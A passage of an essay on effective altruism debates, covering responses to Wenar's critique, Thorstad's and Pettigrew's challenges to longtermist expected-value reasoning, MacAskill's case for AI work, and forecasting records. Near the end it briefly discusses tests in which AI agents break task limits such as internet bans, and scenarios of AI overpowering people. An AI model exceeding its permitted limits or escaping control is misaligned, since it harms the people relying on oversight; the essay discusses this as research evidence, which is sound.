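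John Q was less fair when he described Wenar's central premise as the claim that aid is generally counterproductive. Wenar had expressly denied that aid doesn't work, and had compared it to a drug with known side effects. In the comments on John Q's post, Derek Bowman restated the argument more carefully. He said that a serious analysis needs good evidence about both benefits and harms, and that effective altruists' analysis is not serious because they often have speculative evidence of the benefits and show little interest in the harms. Another commenter replied that if Wenar meant only that GiveWell had overstated benefits and understated risks, effective altruists could accept the point and correct their calculations. For bednets, at least, the correction would be small.

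Chappell goes further and predicts that more people will die because Wenar's essay discourages readers from giving. A participant in the discussion of the *Open Letter to Young EAs* objected that this effect is very hard to measure, and that readers might give to other effective charities instead. One forum member was left wondering whether their own donations had done good, which is slight evidence for Chappell's fear. But Chappell is confidently predicting an action's remote effects without data, which is what Wenar accuses effective altruists of doing.

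### What other readers granted him

Wenar's argument that donors must share the credit for a saved life persuaded few people on the forum. Parfit had already shown, with his example of four rescuers, why a decision should depend on the difference it makes. One reader of the *Open Letter to Young EAs* added the example of the Heimlich manoeuvre for choking. The person who performs it saves a life, the instructor saves every life that results from the lessons, and Henry Heimlich saved many more by inventing it. All these claims can be true even though the lives claimed add up to more than the manoeuvre saved. Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed that Wenar's reasoning was confused, but thought Wenar had noticed a real problem, that EA may exaggerate the impact people can have.

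Cotton-Barratt was also among the most generous readers of the *Open Letter to Young EAs*. He told Chappell that he was not keen to defend its details but had found it helpful to read. He liked the exercise of imagining the harm a decision could do, because it makes people think concretely when they get caught up in abstractions, though he would have them imagine the harms of inaction too. Chappell replied that badly reasoned texts can prompt helpful thoughts in smart people, but that magazine readers who know nothing else about EA won't make the same corrections. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the audience matters. The letter was for people who already know the movement's arguments, and he would have felt bad if the *Wired* essay were someone's only exposure to them.

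Philosophers were divided too. Chappell saw prominent colleagues share the essay as proof that they had been right to dismiss EA. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol who writes about decision theory, published a critical reply, which Eric Schliesser summarised on Crooked Timber. Pettigrew took the essay to claim that the charities GiveWell recommends do harm as well as good, and that nobody can be certain which they will do. He accepted some of the harms and favoured a wiser altruism that pays more attention to local knowledge. But he thought neither claim was a reason to abandon EA, because helping only those nearby would mean abandoning many of the people who suffer most.

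Pettigrew also criticised the alternative he saw in the essay, the story of a philosopher who surfs in Indonesia and helps a friend's community there. He thought it far too individualistic. A commenter named Matt called this a misreading, because Wenar admired the surfer for trying to shift power to the islanders and wanted a political response to poverty.

Schliesser also wants a political response. He is willing to assume that GiveWell does more good than harm, but complains that effective altruists have built a movement without directing it at institutions. Jeremy Bentham's nineteenth-century followers, by contrast, campaigned for education, free trade and representative government. Wenar has a similar aim in his work on the resource curse. He wants rich countries to stop buying oil and minerals from regimes that in effect steal them.

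That proposal needs estimates too. The political theorist Chris Armstrong, commenting on Crooked Timber, pointed to extensive research on the harm economic sanctions often do to the poor, and said that Wenar refuses to engage with it. If Armstrong is right, Wenar is recommending a policy that could badly hurt some of the world's poorest people, and he would need at least a rough estimate of that harm to defend it.

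## Whether claims about the far future and AI can be tested

Anyone who estimates the value of preventing human extinction has to choose most of the inputs because there are no past cases to study, and the estimate changes enormously with those choices. Researchers who want to know whether sanctions hurt the poor, by contrast, can study past sanctions.

### How the longtermist sum depends on its inputs

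Suppose, with round figures for illustration, that the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives (a 1 followed by 16 zeros) and that spending $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. The expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰, or ten billion lives. At $5,000 a life, the same money spent on bednets saves 200,000 lives, so preventing extinction looks 50,000 times better.

The figure of 10¹⁶ comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years, with each person living for a century. He considered this conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. But Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that it assumes a very low risk of extinction. To have even one chance in a hundred million of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity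 would need an extinction risk below two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 percent, about a hundred thousand times higher.

Suppose instead that the risk stays at some constant level *r* in every century. The expected number of further centuries is then

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

At 20 percent, this comes to four centuries. With ten billion lives in each century, the same billion dollars saves an expected 40,000 lives (4 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁶), or 50,000 if you also count the people of this century, so spending the money on bednets would now save more lives.

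| Constant risk per century | Further centuries expected | Future lives saved by the same $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 40,000 |
| 5% | 19 | 190,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 990,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 10 million |

David Thorstad's other paper on the subject, *High risk, low reward*, concludes that believing the world is very dangerous does not strengthen the case for making this century safer, and can weaken it. Suppose you could halve this century's risk. Halving a risk of 20 percent removes ten times as much danger as halving one of 2 percent. But the future you save is also expected to be a tenth as long, because later centuries are just as dangerous. These effects cancel, so either way you gain the value of half a century. If you can only remove a fixed amount of risk, such as one percentage point, the gain is smaller when the risk is higher.

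Thorstad tests several assumptions that might restore the huge numbers. Even if the value of later centuries grows with the square of time, cutting this century's 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth less than five centuries like the present one. Without that growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

The same correction affects real proposals. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that a $250 billion biosecurity programme would, on the most favourable of their three models, save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. They did not account for the other ways humanity might die out. When Thorstad included a total risk of 20 percent a century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

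These results are about consistency, and neither Thorstad nor Bostrom has observed the next thousand centuries. Thorstad takes the 20 percent figure from longtermists to show that their fear about this century fits badly with their hopes for later ones.

### Whether the danger will pass

Longtermists can reply that the risk won't stay constant. The "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before learning to control them, but will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. If the risk is 20 percent in this century and the next, and 0.1 percent in each century after that, the billion dollars saves about eight million expected lives, forty times as many as bednets. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead, the figure drops to about 190,000, because humanity will probably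 die out before the safe period whatever we do now.

Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall in risk is poor. The danger supposedly comes from powerful new technology, and later technology will be even more powerful. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but he says little about how this would happen or why the risk would then fall so far. Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more exact argument, an economic model in which people care less about extra consumption as they get richer and so spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that consumption may drive climate change but is not the main source of the risks that pessimists fear most, such as engineered pandemics and rogue AI. Safety research can also add to the danger, because a device for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

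He sets aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. He says this raises too many questions for one paper. That may be true, but the omission leaves him without an answer to people who expect AI to settle humanity's prospects within decades.

Chappell objects to how Thorstad uses the doubts he raises. In *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025), Chappell argues that longtermists don't need the time of perils hypothesis to be likely. A 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, unless some opposite possibility cancels it out. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to calculate with only the most plausible model of the future.

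He is right about the logic, but the effect of a 1 percent chance that risk falls depends on how far it falls. If it falls to 0.1 percent a century, a 1 percent chance of those eight million lives contributes 80,000 expected lives. Adding the 99 percent chance that risk stays at 20 percent brings the total to about 130,000, fewer than bednets save. If risk falls to one in a million a century, the future again holds about 10¹⁶ lives, and the same 1 percent chance contributes 80 million.

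A commenter on Chappell's post first objected that it seemed wildly overconfident to give such tiny risks to distant centuries, but then withdrew the objection. The risk per century only has to fall in proportion to the time humanity has already survived, to 1 in 50 in the fiftieth century and 1 in 1,000 in the thousandth, for the expected length of the future to have no upper limit. A long record of survival is also a reason to expect falling risk, so this argument supports longtermism better than a bare figure of 1 percent does.

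Thorstad answers that people can always think of another unlikely possibility with enormous stakes, so a surprising claim needs a good argument before it deserves a probability of even 1 percent. Chappell accepts that some claims deserve almost no credence, and he dismisses Pascal's mugger for that reason. They disagree about whether the claim that the future will be safe is one of these, and events in their lifetimes probably won't settle the question.

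### Fanaticism and the fear of a terrible future

Fanaticism means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any likely, moderate good. In the opening calculation, spending the billion dollars has a one-in-a-million chance of affecting humanity's survival. Someone who follows expected value still prefers spending the money this way to saving about 200,000 people with bednets.

This is less strange if the danger is likely. If Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI is roughly right, many people working together might have a real chance of preventing a catastrophe, and each donor's tiny contribution resembles a single vote in an election. The charge of fanaticism is more serious when the whole project has almost no chance of making a difference.

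Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, grants longtermists their values and changes only the rule for choosing under uncertainty. He imagines a birdwatcher who can go to a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or to another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 birds, but it seems perfectly rational to prefer the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak has a rule that allows for this preference. For three outcomes running from worst to best, with values *u₁*, *u₂* and *u₃* and probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃*, it is:

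value = u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃)(u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃)(u₃ − u₂)

You start from the worst outcome and add each improvement, weighted by a function *R* of the probability of doing at least that well. If R(x) = x, this is ordinary expected value. Pettigrew uses R(x) = x¹·⁵, which gives the improvements less weight. The 50% chance of 100 birds is then worth about 35 birds.

He applies Buchak's rule to a model in which a billion years of happiness has a value of 10¹⁹ and a billion years of misery −10¹⁹. He gives the happy future a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one 1 in 10 million, and divides the rest between extinction and a range of middling futures. Under ordinary expected value, the happy future counts a hundred times as much as the miserable one. Buchak's rule gives the happy future a weight of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and the miserable one about 15 × 10⁻⁸, so the miserable future counts about five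 times as much.

Preventing extinction makes a good future and a bad one more likely in the same proportion. A moderately risk-averse longtermist should therefore prefer doing nothing to preventing extinction, and should most prefer a charity that ends humanity painlessly. Pettigrew adds that when we choose for others and could harm them, we should give extra weight to the cautious among them. If so, the conclusion might apply even to longtermists who don't mind risk themselves.

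Pettigrew does not advocate extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermists' values or with judging acts by their consequences, but he remains agnostic. His result is also less robust than it first appears. At the same level of risk aversion, it reverses if art, science and other such goods make the happy future more than about 2.5 times better. It can also reverse if the money improves the future as well as prolonging it, as many longtermists hope it will.

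Chappell replied in the comments on *Longtermism, risk and extinction*, Pettigrew's version of the paper for the EA Forum. He wrote that ordinary people would think you insane if you asked them whether to destroy the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million risk of a terrible future, when a wonderful one was far more likely. People adopt Buchak's rule mainly because it fits intuitions about risk, so he saw no reason to give it any credibility once it implied that destroying the world was the right choice.

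Pettigrew answered that expected value is unintuitive here too. Most people would refuse to let a million people die to raise the chance of a billion-year future by 1 in 10¹⁴. His figures don't quite work, since in his own model that increase is worth only about 100,000 years of life, but an increase of 1 in 10¹⁰ would be large enough. Chappell said that the case for expected value doesn't rest on intuition alone. That is true, but he also thinks people are entitled to reject a calculation when it favours something monstrous, and critics of longtermism can reject its calculations on the same grounds.

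### The case for working on AI now

MacAskill has meanwhile turned to nearer-term concerns. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), he argues that EA should take on making the transition to advanced AI go well, rather than fade away or go back to concentrating on global health and animals. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He wants EA to work in areas that he thinks ordinary AI safety work neglects, including the character of AI systems, their possible welfare, their power to persuade, and the danger that a few people will use them to seize control. He says that technical safety researchers can already earn around $1 million a year at some employers, while almost nobody is training people for these other areas.

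His case depends less on the number of future lives than on AI changing a great deal within about ten years. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* makes a related argument that even a strong longtermist should think many projects rival preventing existential catastrophe.

MacAskill suggests that about half of the movement's online debate should be about the transition, and that perhaps 15 percent of its people should work outside the traditional causes for now, rising to 30 percent or more. He would keep global health work going. He also expects hundreds of people to have very large sums to donate, totaling billions of dollars, because AI has raised the value of what they own. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, has announced on the EA Forum that it is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and launching a Transformative AI Fund, mainly for AI safety and governance.

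He says he would reconsider if better-than-human AI hasn't arrived after the current surge of investment, because he would then expect it to take much longer. He treats his own focus as a plan for the next five years. Events can therefore show whether he is wrong about timing, but they can hardly show whether another person working on the rights of AI systems did more good than that person would have done by distributing bednets.

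People can also care about extinction without counting trillions of future people, because it would kill everyone now alive. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?: Longtermism's Limited Role*. Governments already spend money to reduce their citizens' risk of dying, and they can judge protection against catastrophes by the same standard.

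In the illustrative figures, $1 billion cuts the risk that everyone dies by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 expected lives at $125,000 each. If each person has forty years left, the cost is about $3,000 per year of life. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, as Thorstad notes, so by their own standards they should pay for the reduction.

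A donor who could buy bednets instead should not spend a billion dollars to cut the risk from AI by 1 in a million, because the nets would save 25 times as many people. To match the nets, the money would have to cut the risk by 1 in 40,000. If the risk is 1 in 10 and falls within the lifetimes of people now alive, that means removing 1/4,000 of it. This seems possible, though nobody has measured what a billion dollars of safety work achieves. The argument still relies on guesses, but they are about the next few decades, and evidence about some of them is arriving.

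### What forecasts and tests can show

Estimates of extinction risk vary widely. Participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median of 19 percent for extinction by 2100. In August 2022 users of Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts, put the probability at about 2 percent, according to Pettigrew. Nobody can score these forecasts early enough to use the result, or at all if extinction happens.

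Forecasters can, however, build a record on nearer questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, against 3 percent for the median AI expert. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3 percent and the experts 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters more badly. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will advance, but they could still be right that humans will keep control of it.

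The behaviour of AI systems provides more direct evidence. Researchers can give an AI agent a task with clear limits, such as a ban on using the internet, and count how often it breaks them. They can then add a safeguard and repeat the task to see whether the agent breaks the limits less often.

This is the kind of feedback Wenar wants, because it can prove people wrong. If agents keep breaking their limits when no one is deliberately misusing them, anyone who expected otherwise will have to reconsider.

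But misbehaviour would lead to catastrophe only if the systems were also capable of overpowering people and people failed to stop them. An agent that breaks a rule in a test may be far too weak to overpower people, and its developers may catch it easily.

It is also hard to say how far such a result should move an estimate. Suppose you start from Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 and then learn that an agent has broken out of a test. If you think this was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, the odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, and the probability rises to about 18 percent. If you think it was equally likely in both worlds, the probability stays at 10 percent. Nobody has a record of past worlds from which to work out the ratio, so two careful people can accept the same test result and still reach very different estimates.

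Wenar's question, whether you know enough to make recommendations with high stakes for others, is therefore difficult for anyone working on AI. A participant in the discussion of the *Open Letter to Young EAs* proposed also asking what would be lost by waiting for better knowledge, and who will act if you don't. AI companies will make decisions whether or not their critics know enough, and a recommendation based on sketchy information may be reasonable when nobody has anything better. The companies could use the same reasoning to excuse themselves, since each can say that its rivals will go ahead anyway. The reasoning is stronger for someone who recommends testing a system before release than for someone who recommends building it, because a mistaken test usually causes a delay that people can later make up.
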